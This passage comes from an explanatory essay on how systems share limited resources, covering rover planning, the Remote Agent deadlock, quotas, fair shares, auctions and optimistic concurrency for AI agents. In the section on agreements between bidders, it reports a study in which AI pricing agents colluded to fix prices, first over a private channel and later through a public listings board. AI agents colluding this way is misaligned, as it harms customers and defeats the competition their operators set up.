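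Every ten seconds, the four machines choose one of themselves to appoint the leader. That machine picks the one whose temperature and battery are furthest from their limits, but it keeps the current leader unless conditions have changed a lot, because handing over the job every time a battery dropped by one percent would be wasteful. Another machine, the "designated survivor", holds a copy of the leader's information in case the leader fails.

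The leader runs a planning program called MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive), which models three resources:

- Time: a hardware timer outside the planner's control shuts every machine down at 25 and 55 minutes past the hour, so each working session lasts 25 minutes.
- Battery charge: it has to stay above a floor, for example 20 percent. The base station draws its power from the lander and has no battery.
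- Processor temperature: the limit is 65°C. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before reaching it.

Like Perseverance's scheduler, MEXEC places tasks in order of priority and rejects any that don't fit. It reviews the plan once a second and makes a new one if a task fails or a conflict appears.

The rovers keep some authority. The leader hands each task over about five seconds before it is due, and the rover's own controller checks the conditions again because the leader's information may be out of date. The controller rejects a task that needs more charge than the rover has left. It can also delay a task, or declare it failed if the rover crosses a limit partway through.

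When a rover drops out of the mapping work, the others carry on, because each has its own part of the area. When one drops out of formation driving, the leader orders the remaining rovers to stop. It then waits until all three are ready, unless operators on Earth have excluded the missing rover from the experiment.

Handling the loss of the leader takes more care, since two planners giving orders at once would be worse than none. Each rover discards the tasks it has not yet started and waits for the running ones to end. It then reports to the new leader, which starts planning only when every participating machine has reported. Rabideau and colleagues say the team loses at most ten seconds this way, which probably assumes that the running tasks end promptly.

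The weakest point is the order to stop, because if it arrives late, the rovers can keep driving for a while without coordination. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that no design can prevent this when messages may be delayed. They reduced the order to a single task number to give it the best chance of getting through a poor link.

In tests on Earth, the rovers mapped areas of up to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation to points 6 to 20 metres away, over ground ranging from nearly clear to thick with rocks and craters. When one rover could not keep to its path, the others stopped as intended. The machines built for the flight also ran through more than nine hours of waking and sleeping in a cleanroom, without driving. The planner responded correctly to sudden drops in battery charge and jumps in temperature. Rabideau and colleagues give no failure rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the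 system will be. The system has not yet been tested on the Moon. JPL planned for CADRE to arrive in 2026 on IM-3, a lander built by Intuitive Machines, but the landing was still ahead in mid-November (Jspace News, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*, 2026).

### The cost of searching for a better plan

Neither Perseverance's scheduler nor CADRE's looks for the best plan. A method that does is mixed-integer programming, in which the designer writes the problem as a set of linear inequalities, lets some variables take only whole values, and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. For the probe, let xⱼₛ be 1 if job j starts at minute s, and 0 otherwise. Each job starts once, so its values of x must add up to 1. If pⱼ is the power that job j draws, the limit for any given minute is

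Σ pⱼxⱼₛ ≤ 100,

where the sum covers every combination of job and start time that would have the job running in that minute. The solver can shift any job to make room for another, so it makes no difference which job comes first in the list.

NASA has tried this on the power supply of a simulated space habitat with no crew on board. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the planner treated each electrical load as a job and used SCIP, an open-source solver. It had to limit the power drawn at any moment and the energy used over two hours. It also had to follow rules such as keeping two systems on or off together, or never leaving a system off for more than 30 minutes. The first version handled 13 loads and a later one 24, with roughly 50 operating rules.

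The main objection to searching is that it can take too long. Ten jobs with 41 possible start times each allow more than 10 quadrillion timetables. Good solvers skip almost all of them, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Engineers ran into this with Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a series of late problems with its planner. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time because it kept making choices and undoing them. One reason was that the tests had assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when it could take over an hour. Another was that the mission had cut the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the gaps between activities that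 had let the planner avoid backtracking.

With little time left, the team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst combinations. It tested 88 plans that started at or near the times when the plan's shape would change. The planner still failed to find a plan for about 0.5 percent of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

This is a problem for planning, because a search takes longest when the resource is tight, which is also when it is most useful. Perseverance's designers accepted that their scheduler would sometimes miss a plan that exists, in return for an answer within a minute or so. The habitat's planner limits its search to the next two hours. Both choices are sensible for machines that can't wait long for an answer, but they give up part of the benefit of planning jointly.

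### When the estimates are wrong

A planner also depends on estimates of how long jobs take and how much of each resource they use, and these are often wrong. Suppose the probe follows its plan by the clock and the drill needs 21 minutes instead of 20. At minute 20 the camera starts while the drill is still running, and the heater, drill and camera together draw 130 watts and trip the supply.

Padding every estimate, as Curiosity's engineers did, guards against this but wastes capacity. The alternative is to replan when something changes. On the probe, the arbiter would detect that the drill was still running and delay the camera. The drill could even run until minute 30, since the camera could then run from minute 30 to minute 50 alongside the radio. According to slides from JPL (2025), the events that make Perseverance's planner build a new schedule include the rover waking up, an activity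 failing, and an activity ending earlier or later than expected.

According to slides from JPL (2022), replanning more often would make the rover more responsive, but it takes a lot of computing on a 133-megahertz processor that has many other programs to run.

Better estimates could reduce the need for replanning, but they also take computing time. In *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators*, Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues (2024) explain that a simple model may leave out how a spacecraft's systems affect one another, while a detailed one may be too slow to run on board or may need measurements the spacecraft can't take.

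CADRE's engineers faced this choice when modeling temperature. A rover's processor heats up quickly for about two minutes and then more slowly, but MEXEC can only represent a steady rate. The engineers considered splitting each task into parts to follow the curve more closely. Their simulations suggested that this would help little compared with replanning more often, so they kept the steady rate. This approximation works because each plan covers at most 25 minutes and starts from fresh measurements. It would be riskier on a probe that plans a whole day ahead.

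### The Remote Agent deadlock

A planner, whether a scheduler, a solver or a language model, is one more program that can fail. The software that carries out its plans can also fail, as Remote Agent's did in flight.

The system had three main parts. A planner turned the mission's goals into a flexible timetable. The Executive broke the timetable down into commands and sent them to the spacecraft. A program called Livingstone used sensor readings to work out whether equipment was working properly, and suggested repairs if it wasn't. If the Executive could not carry out a plan or repair it, it was to put the spacecraft into a safe state and request a new plan.

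The system still needed arbitration while the plan ran. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that one of the Executive's tasks might try to switch a camera on while another tried to switch it off. A task therefore had to lock a setting in a shared table before changing it. A background program, the daemon, ran whenever the table or the recorded state of the spacecraft changed, and checked that the two agreed.

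In the spring of 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund's group examined this part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker works through every order in which the steps of several programs can interleave, whereas an ordinary test tries only one. To keep the number of cases manageable, the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. The group found five errors, including one that let a task end without releasing its lock if the daemon interrupted it at the moment of release.

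Another error was in the daemon. Before going to sleep, it compared two counts to see whether anything had changed during its last check. If a change arrived after the comparison but before the daemon was asleep, the daemon missed it and went to sleep. The group suggested making the comparison and the start of the wait a critical section, which other tasks can't interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The Executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives complete.

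The team had found the cause by late afternoon. Two tasks in the Executive took turns signaling each other. One of them checked for a new signal, found none and prepared to wait. The signal arrived between the check and the wait, so the task missed it. The other task would not signal again until it received a signal from the first, so both waited indefinitely. A critical section would have prevented this deadlock, but putting locks in a fixed order would not have, because neither task held a lock that the other needed.

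It was the same mistake that SPIN had found in the daemon, but in a different part of the Executive that programmers wrote after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had never triggered it.

The team created a new six-hour scenario, tested it overnight, ran it on Friday 21 May and completed the remaining objectives. The team also wrote a fix for the fault, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had received little testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours.

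That same Friday, the team gave Havelund's group the source code without saying where the fault was. Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning a model checker had reported the deadlock. Some members had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the earlier check is better evidence that the method can find errors nobody suspects. For that earlier check, building the model by hand took about 12 person-weeks, and running the checks took another week. The researchers later developed tools that automate much of the work.

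The deadlock did no lasting damage, partly because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch Remote Agent off. CADRE may need a similar safeguard. Its elections can replace a leader that drops out, but they choose leaders by temperature and battery charge. If MEXEC hung on a cool, well-charged rover, as Remote Agent did on a healthy spacecraft, that rover might remain leader. The fallback would then be the hardware timer, which shuts down all four machines within 25 minutes and restarts them whatever the planner is doing.

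## Divide the resource by quotas, fair shares or prices

Under a ranking or a joint plan, every component depends on an arbiter to decide which job runs and when. Dividing the resource removes much of this dependence by giving each component its own part to use as it chooses. That part may be a fixed quota, a share that changes with demand, or whatever the component can buy.

### Fixed quotas

Suppose several components share a supply with a limit L, and component i has a quota qᵢ. If

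q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ L

and every component stays within its own quota, the total cannot exceed L, even if all of them reach their maximum at the same moment. No component needs to know what the others are doing. On the 100-watt probe, each component would only have to check its own draw.

Aircraft designers use quotas mainly to stop a fault in one program from harming another. Each function of an aircraft used to have its own computer, which kept faults from spreading between functions. Newer designs put many functions on one machine to save weight and power. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, Rushby (1999) examined how to restore that separation by dividing the machine into partitions.

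The industry standard for doing this is ARINC 653. Lukić, Friedrich and Durak (2025) explain in *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation of ARINC 653–Compliant Avionics* that each partition has its own memory and runs only in preset time windows. The windows sit inside a repeating "major frame". For each partition, the designer sets how long a window lasts, how often it recurs and when it starts in the frame. In one example, the frame lasts one second. Partition 1 starts at 0 ms and 500 ms, partition 2 at about 200 ms, and partition 3 at about 350 ms. If partition 2 gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own window, and partition 3 still starts on time. One computer can therefore run flight-critical software alongside much less critical software.

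The separation fails if partitions can still affect each other through something the designer did not divide. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, warns that one partition can slow another by accessing shared memory. The operating system therefore has to block each partition from using shared resources except during its own window.

Isolation can also leave a lot of capacity unused. Four equal quotas of 25 watts would keep the probe within its limit, but nothing could run, since even the camera needs 30 watts. Unequal quotas would help a little, but if they stayed the same all hour, at most two of the four jobs could run, because any three need at least 120 watts between them. Quotas that change during the hour, like the windows in an aircraft computer, could fit all four, but someone would first have to work out the timetable that the quotas would enforce.

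Equal quotas work much better for the probe's energy than for its power, because a job can draw its energy a little at a time but needs all of its power at once. An equal split of the 100 watt-hours gives each of the four components 25. The heater and the drill need only 20 each, the radio 12.5 and the camera 10. The probe would still need a separate limit on power.

### Budgets and admission control for AI agents

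An AI agent's token budget is a stock, like the probe's energy, so quotas suit it fairly well. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, unnoticed until a $47,000 bill arrived.

Ye and Tan's remedy is to give each agent a contract that sets its budget, time limit, tools, and conditions for success and for stopping. An agent may pass work to other agents, but the budgets it gives them cannot total more than its own. The delegating agent first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, and can divide the rest according to how hard each task looks. With 100,000 tokens, a 10 percent reserve and three tasks weighted 2, 1 and 1, the agents would get 45,000, 22,500 and 22,500 tokens. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes back into a common pool.

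In one experiment, Ye and Tan had one agent write Python code while a second agent tested it and asked for changes. They ran 70 problems both with and without a contract.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds of revision | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90 percent. Pairs working under it solved about five fewer problems, a difference that is not statistically significant, although 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The 50,000-token quota probably had little to do with the reduction in token use, because the reported average and variance imply that no pair under contract used more than about 30,000 tokens. Most of the reduction must come from the contract's other measures, which limited the pairs to three rounds instead of six, capped their calls to the model and gave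 them repeated updates on their usage.

A second experiment tested the rule about passing on budgets, with three agents researching 50 topics in turn. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives a model call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one. Ye and Tan's count of zero violations therefore applies to the budgets the agents were given, and quotas protect the total only when agents stay within them. Capping the length of each reply reduces the possible overshoot.

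Keeping the total of all budgets correct is harder when the agents run on different machines. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with duplicated messages, broken connections and crashes. If a grant of 10,000 tokens arrives twice and the agent counts both, the total is 10,000 tokens too high. The paper therefore treats a budget as credit that only one holder can have at a time, because a number is too easy to copy.

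Budgets also do not control timing. The eleven coding agents that overloaded their provider in April 2026 could all have been well within their budgets. Admission control deals with this problem by refusing or delaying new work before it can overload the resource. The scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues built after that incident limits the number of simultaneous requests. It raises the limit by half a request at a time while replies come back quickly, and halves it when replies slow down or an error occurs. A limit of 8 would drop to 4 after one error and need eight good readings to recover. If at least half of the recent requests fail, the scheduler rejects everything for ten seconds and then lets one request through as a test.

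The researchers compared agents with and without the scheduler in seven simulated scenarios. With five agents, none failed either way. With ten or more, 73 to 100 percent failed without the scheduler and 0 to 18 percent failed with it. The scheduled runs took longer, partly because most of the unscheduled agents failed early.

Automatic retries mattered more than admission control, which had done little on its own. When the researchers replayed the April incident with one part of the scheduler switched off at a time, all eleven agents still finished without admission control, but seven failed without retries. Having one program handle all the retries also matters, because agents that retry on their own can all come back at the same moment and overload the provider again. Smaller differences in these tests may be due to chance, because the complete scheduler lost two of eleven agents in the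 main test of this scenario and none when the researchers reran it for the comparison.

Both systems can leave capacity idle when an agent needs less than its allowance. An arbiter could instead cap only the team's total use, an approach researchers have tested against individual quotas, or adjust each component's share to its demand.

### Fair shares

The usual rule for adjusting shares is max-min fairness. An allocation is max-min fair if no user could get more without taking it from a user who has the same amount or less. To find it, the arbiter raises every user's amount at the same rate, stopping for each user who has enough, until the resource runs out. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20 percent, that user gets 20 percent and the others get 40 percent each. A fixed quota of one third each would leave 13 percent idle.

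Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, extended this rule to several resources at once. They wanted to keep two of its advantages: every user can count on an equal share, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need. They had seen users exploit systems that lacked the second advantage. For example, they report that when one search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80 percent, users ran pointless loops to reach the target.

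An equal share is less clearly defined when there are several resources. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each run of user A's task needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each run of user B's task needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One run of A's task takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource, the one it uses the largest fraction of. One run of B's task takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

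Dominant resource fairness gives both users the same fraction of their dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible. If A gets y runs and B gets z, the conditions are

2y/9 = z/3, y + 3z ≤ 9 and 4y + z ≤ 18.

The solution is y = 3 and z = 2.

| | Processors | Memory | Share of dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 runs | 3 | 12 GB | 12/18 = 2/3 |
| B, 2 runs | 6 | 2 GB | 6/9 = 2/3 |
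| Unused | 0 | 4 GB | – |

A scheduler can reach this result without solving equations if it always gives the next run to the user with the smallest dominant share. If A goes first, the runs go to A, B, A, B and A, and then all the processors are in use.

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the rule has four properties, which Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) define formally in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*:

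- Every user does at least as well as with an equal split of everything. Half the cluster would give A only 2.25 runs and B only 1.5.
- No user would rather have another user's allocation.
- Nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.
- Nobody gains by misreporting their needs, whatever the others report.

Overstating its needs doesn't help a component. Suppose B claims to need 4 processors per run instead of 3. The rule still gives B two thirds of the processors, which is 6, but at the claimed rate these are enough for only 1.5 runs. The rule therefore gives B only 1.5 GB of memory, so B can complete 1.5 runs instead of the 2 it could have completed by reporting its needs accurately.

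These proofs assume that each user needs the resources in fixed proportions and can use part of a run. Parkes and colleagues showed that, when users can only use whole runs, no rule can combine truthfulness with the equal-split guarantee and full efficiency. In their example, two devices each need 51 watts from a 100-watt supply. Only one can run, so an efficient rule has to pick one. If the other then reports needing only 50 watts, the guarantee entitles it to 50. The remaining 50 are useless to its rival, so an efficient rule gives it those as well, and the false report lets it run. They gave up truthfulness and designed a rule that keeps efficiency, the guarantee and a weaker version of freedom from envy.

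Fairness can also lower the total benefit. With two resources and many users, the rule can achieve as little as about half the highest possible total. Parkes and colleagues proved that the same is true of any rule that guarantees an equal split, prevents envy or gives users no benefit from lying, so switching to another such rule would not remove the problem.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, object that real jobs come and go at random. They argue that truthfulness matters little in such conditions and prefer proportional fairness, which in the simplest case maximizes the product of the users' amounts. In the cluster example, it would give A about 4.1 runs and B about 1.6, with nothing left idle. Their argument is strong for components that one team wrote and tested, since the team can check each component's reported needs, but weaker where strangers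 share a machine, as the pointless loops showed.

### Prices

Fair shares reflect how much each component needs but not how soon. Prices can reflect urgency, because a component that can't wait can offer more. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler developed this idea in 1988 in *Markets and Computation*, which proposed "agoric" systems (from the Greek word for marketplace), where programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another.

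Miller and Drexler's main argument is that a central allocator could divide resources well only if it knew what every program could do with a little more memory or a little less time, and that knowledge is spread among thousands of programmers. With prices, each program only has to compare a resource's price with its value to that program. They accepted that for small programs and small purchases, the bookkeeping and negotiation would outweigh any benefit, so they expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade."

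A component can gain by lying about its needs even when prices divide the resources. Ghodsi and colleagues considered a market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. In the cluster example, this market gives the same result as proportional fairness. But if B falsely claims to need 2 GB per run instead of 1 GB, it gets enough for 1.8 runs instead of 1.6.

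An auction can avoid this problem for a single item. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed the design in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe his work as the first serious attempt by an economist to study the detailed rules of markets and design better ones.

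On the probe, suppose the heater runs from minute 0 to minute 30, which leaves 60 watts for the first 20 minutes. That power is worth 8 points to the drill, which cannot run later because of the radio. It is worth 5 points to the camera, which could take its pictures later in poorer light. Each bids what the power is worth to it, so the drill wins, pays 5 points and gains 3. The table shows what happens if one of them changes its bid.

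| Drill's bid | Camera's bid | Result | Drill's gain | Camera's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Drill pays 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | Drill pays 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Camera pays 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | Camera pays 8 | 0 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | Drill pays 0 | 8 | 0 |

The drill gains nothing by bidding less than 8, and loses its 3 points if it bids less than 5. The camera can win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains that this is because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. If the winner had to pay its own bid, the drill would do best to guess the camera's bid and offer slightly more.

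Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, chose a second-price auction for selling short slices of processor time for this reason. They also noticed a form of starvation peculiar to processors, where a program that bids too little never runs and so can't raise its bid. They solved this by having bids rise automatically while a program waits, much as other schedulers raise the priority of a job that has waited a long time. For example, if the price of a slice stays at 5, and a program's bid rises by 1 per slice and returns to 0 after each run, the program gets about a fifth of the processor. If starting bids are capped, a program whose bid rises at the fastest rate is certain to run eventually, as long as it can pay.

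### Agreements between bidders

The second-price rule is vulnerable to collusion, as the last line of the auction table shows. If the camera agrees to bid 0, the drill gets the power for nothing and gains 8 points. If it then gives 2 of them to the camera, they end up with 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 0. Graham and Marshall (1987) found that such a group of bidders, called a ring, gains only if it includes the two bidders who value the item most. If a third component outside the agreement bid 6, the drill would have to pay 6 even if the camera bid 0.

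The second-price rule, which makes honest bidding the best strategy, also makes it hard to profit from breaking such an agreement. The drill still bids 8, so the camera gains nothing by bidding after all. If winners paid their own bids, the drill would have to bid low, say 1, to benefit from the agreement, and the camera could then cheat by bidding 2. This fits the proof in *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) that rings unable to control their members' bids can remove all competition among themselves in a second-price auction, but not in one where the winner pays its own bid.

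In this example the drill still gets the power, which is the right outcome. If the points only circulate inside the probe, the operators lose no money. But a price of 0 suggests that no other component has a use for the power, which would mislead operators who use prices to decide whether to add a battery.

An agreement between bidders can also send power to the wrong component. Suppose the 60 watts can go either to the drill, which values them at 8 points, or to the camera and a second instrument, which need 30 watts each and value them at 3 points each. An extended version of Vickrey's rule accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. If all three bid honestly, the drill gets the power. If the camera alone raises its bid to 8, the two instruments win with 11 points, but the camera has to pay 5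 points for power it values at 3. If both instruments agree to bid 8, the drill misses its only chance to run and they pay nothing, because the other bidders' best total would still be 8 if either instrument were removed.

Dominant resource fairness resists collusion better. Parkes and colleagues proved that users who misreport together cannot all gain, although their model has no side payments like the drill's 2 points.

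Recent AI agents form such agreements readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent bought goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit from selling them. In this kind of game, known as Bertrand competition, customers go to the cheapest seller, so prices should fall towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

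Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic links this to AI agents' tendency to behave similarly in the same situation, which can eliminate ordinary competition. The evidence of collusion is clearer when the agents had a private channel, because they put their agreement into words. Equal prices can also result from fierce competition if they are close to cost, and Anthropic does not give the agents' prices. The agents were also sellers, while the probe's components would be buyers. Even so, keeping AI agents from talking may not be enough to prevent collusion in an auction, since they could use any public record of bids as they used the listings.

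### Large loads, unequal budgets and importance

Jobs that need a large amount at once are a problem for all these methods. Max-min fairness would give the probe's four jobs 25 watts each, the same as equal quotas, because every job needs more than that. An auction can sell all 60 watts to one buyer, but it also has to sell them for long enough to finish the job. Drexler and Miller's short slices suit programs that can stop and resume. If the probe sold power by the minute, the drill could buy 19 minutes, lose the twentieth to a higher bid and leave the hole unfinished. Selling 20-minute blocks avoids this, but the operators then have to choose blocks that match the jobs. If they let components bid for any combination of minutes and watts, the arbiter has to search for the best set of bids, which can become as slow as joint planning.

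Budgets raise a different problem, because a component can't bid more than it has. If the drill has only 4 points left, the camera wins the early slot with its bid of 5, even though the power is worth more to the drill. Unequal budgets make sense where several owners have paid different amounts, as with the shared Earth-observation satellite. On a probe with one owner, the operators hand out the points, so giving the drill twice as many is a way of ranking it higher. Weighted fair shares raise the same problem, because someone has to choose the weights.

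Urgency is also different from importance. A bid can show how much a component would lose by waiting. The camera may have two minutes to photograph a passing dust devil, while the heater can wait until minute 30 and lose nothing. But missing the picture would do the mission little harm, and a frozen battery could end it. The heater's bid could rise as its last possible start approaches, but that helps only if it still has enough points. Giving it enough points to always win would amount to giving it top priority.

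It is simpler to reserve power for whatever keeps the probe running and divide only the rest. The auction between the drill and the camera already works this way, because the heater gets its 40 watts before the bidding starts.

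## Let the components settle conflicts among themselves

Under a ranking, a joint plan or a system of shares, a central program or person still decides who gets what. One argument for removing this arbiter is speed, because a system that sends every request through one point can go no faster than that point. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, put hundreds of coding agents on one project and added an "integrator" agent to control quality and resolve conflicts. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved.

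When an arbiter fails, everything that depends on it can stop too, as happened when Remote Agent's Executive halted on Deep Space 1.

An arbiter also has only the information that components report to it. On the probe, the drill's controller can detect unusually hard rock from the motor's current. To use this information, a planner would need a message about the rock, a model of how hardness affects drilling time, and time to build a new plan. Miller and Drexler used a similar argument to justify prices, but it also supports letting components settle conflicts directly.

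### Work on a copy, then check

The main way to do this without locks is optimistic concurrency, which works in four steps:

1. A component reads the shared record and notes which version it has read.
2. It works out its change on a private copy, while others do the same.
3. It submits the change, and a short check looks for conflicts with anything saved since step 1.
4. If there is no conflict, the change takes effect. If there is one, the check refuses the change and the component starts again from the current version.

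The method is optimistic because it assumes conflicts will be rare. It comes from databases, and *Omega* (Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues, 2013) cites Kung and Robinson's *On optimistic methods for concurrency control* (1981) as an early source.

On the 100-watt probe, the shared record could be a timetable in which the radio already has its slot. The heater, the drill and the camera all read it, and each tries to book a start at minute 0. The check keeps the bookings within the power limit, but which job loses depends on the order in which the bookings arrive. If the heater's arrives first and the drill's second, they use up the limit and the check refuses the camera's. The camera then reads the timetable again and books minute 20, and all four jobs fit. But if the camera's booking arrives before the drill's, the drill can't find a slot unless another component agrees to move.

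The check is still an arbiter, although all it can do is refuse bookings. It doesn't rank, plan or preempt, and on the probe it needs only the timetable and the limit. It must handle one booking at a time, or two bookings could pass at once and together exceed the limit, just as two programs can both write 8 to Dijkstra's counter.

Components hold nothing while they work, so they can't deadlock, but they can starve, and slow ones are most at risk. If other components make conflicting changes at random, once every 10 minutes on average, a component that needs 5 minutes has a 61 percent chance (e^−0.5) of finishing before the next change, while one that needs 30 minutes has a 5 percent chance (e^−3).

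The method only suits work that a component can discard and redo. Little is lost when a booking is refused, but a drill can't undo a partly drilled hole, so the check has to come before the physical action.

### Google's Omega scheduler

Google used this method to assign jobs to machines in clusters of many thousands. More than 80 percent of the jobs were batch jobs, which do a calculation and finish, and many of these were short. The rest were long-running services, which used most of the resources. Placing a service carefully could take tens of seconds, and under a single scheduler the batch jobs had to wait until that was done.

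In Omega, several schedulers work at the same time. Each has a frequently updated copy of the record of who is using which machines, and may claim anything in the cluster that its permissions and priority allow. The central allocator is reduced to a data store with code that checks a few common rules. The schedulers must still agree on when a machine is full and on one scale of importance.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues compared Omega with other designs in simulations based on Google's workloads. They gradually increased the time needed to place jobs, for all jobs in the first design and only for service jobs in the others.

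| Design | Result as placement took longer |
|---|---|
| One scheduler, same procedure for every job | All jobs waited longer, until the scheduler could not keep up |
| One scheduler, with a quick procedure for batch jobs | Average waits were much shorter, but batch jobs still got stuck behind services |
| Central allocator that offers free machines to one scheduler at a time | The slow scheduler tied up nearly all free machines, and some jobs found no place in 1,000 attempts |
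| Omega | Average waits were about the same as with the quick procedure, but batch jobs no longer queued behind services |

Omega did not shorten the average wait compared with the better of the two single schedulers. Its advantages were that one slow decision no longer held up unrelated jobs and that Google could add more schedulers. With three batch schedulers, each could spend about 15 seconds on a job before falling behind, compared with 4 seconds for a single one. Schwarzkopf and colleagues did not expect this to extend easily to hundreds of schedulers. They wrote that their main motive was to make new policies easier to add, rather than speed, because Google had found it surprisingly difficult to keep adding them to a single program.

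Conflicts caused more retries and longer waits when scheduling decisions were slow. In a replay of seven days on one of Google's busiest clusters, service jobs needed at least one retry on average once their scheduler took about ten seconds per job. At that speed, the scheduler also missed its 30-second target for waiting time.

A crude check refuses a change if anything has happened on the machine since the scheduler last read the machine's state. On the probe, it would refuse the camera's booking because the heater's came first, even though the two need only 70 watts together. In Google's tests, this check made conflicts two to three times as frequent.

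Omega has no mechanism to ensure fairness across the cluster. Google limited how much each scheduler could claim and watched for problems afterwards. This was acceptable because fairness was not one of Google's main concerns. Schwarzkopf and colleagues concede that central control makes it easier to guarantee fairness and prevent starvation. Google later moved many of Omega's ideas, including multiple schedulers, into its existing system, Borg.

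### How quickly retries add up

Retries take more work when the components are AI agents. A database can often repeat a refused change in milliseconds, but a language model may have to write a whole document again. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applied optimistic concurrency to agents that work from shared documents.

In Khan's example, several agents are fixing a bug in a web framework. One writes a database migration and another writes tests, both after reading version 3 of a shared description of the database. A third agent then changes the description to a different type of database, creating version 4. Neither of the first two has edited the description, so a check on their own documents finds no conflict, and they save work for the wrong database. S-Bus prevents this by logging the version of each document an agent requests. When the agent submits a change, the server briefly locks the record,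 compares those versions with the current ones, and refuses the change if any are out of date.

Khan tested this in 80 runs in which four agents designed a data pipeline. With the check off, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an out-of-date document. With it on, none of the 638 saved changes did, but the server refused about 15 changes per run and accepted 16.

Conflicts are more frequent when all the agents write to the same document. If each attempt conflicts with probability c, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability c^K. The chance of success within K attempts is therefore

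1 − c^K.

In one test with 16 agents, Khan measured a conflict rate of c = 0.856. S-Bus allows five attempts by default, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.856^5, or about 54 percent. Khan reports 47 percent, which does not follow from the formula. Khan also reports that a 95 percent chance of success takes 19 attempts, but the formula gives 20. The next table applies the formula to conflict rates from a larger test.

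| Agents | Conflict rate | Success within 5 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.676 | 86% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.790 | 69% | 13 |
| 16 | 0.869 | 50% | 22 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 50% | 22 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 77% | 11 |

Khan attributes the lower rate at 64 agents to the server's queue, which spaced out the requests. Without a limit on retries, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − c). At c = 0.856 that is about seven, so an agent that rewrote its document for each attempt would produce about seven versions for every one the server accepted.

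Bursts of conflict make this worse, because an agent that has just failed is likely to fail again. Suppose every attempt fails during busy periods, which make up half the time, and 71.2 percent fail during the other half. The average failure rate is still 85.6 percent, but if an agent makes all five attempts within one period, its chance of success falls from 54 to 41 percent. Khan advises allowing at least twice as many attempts when conflicts come in bursts. Waiting longer after each failure also helps, because some attempts then fall outside the busy period.

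The check detects out-of-date information, but not contradictions. In 180 runs where several agents wrote one shared text, an AI judge found contradictions in every text produced with S-Bus and in 86 percent of those produced without it. S-Bus did worse because it preserved every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed. In separate coding tasks, where each agent had its own document, agents using S-Bus succeeded 70 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 90 percent for agents in AutoGen, a framework in which a supervising agent puts the subtasks in order. Both groups used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and stronger agents might need less supervision.

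### Coding agents that share files

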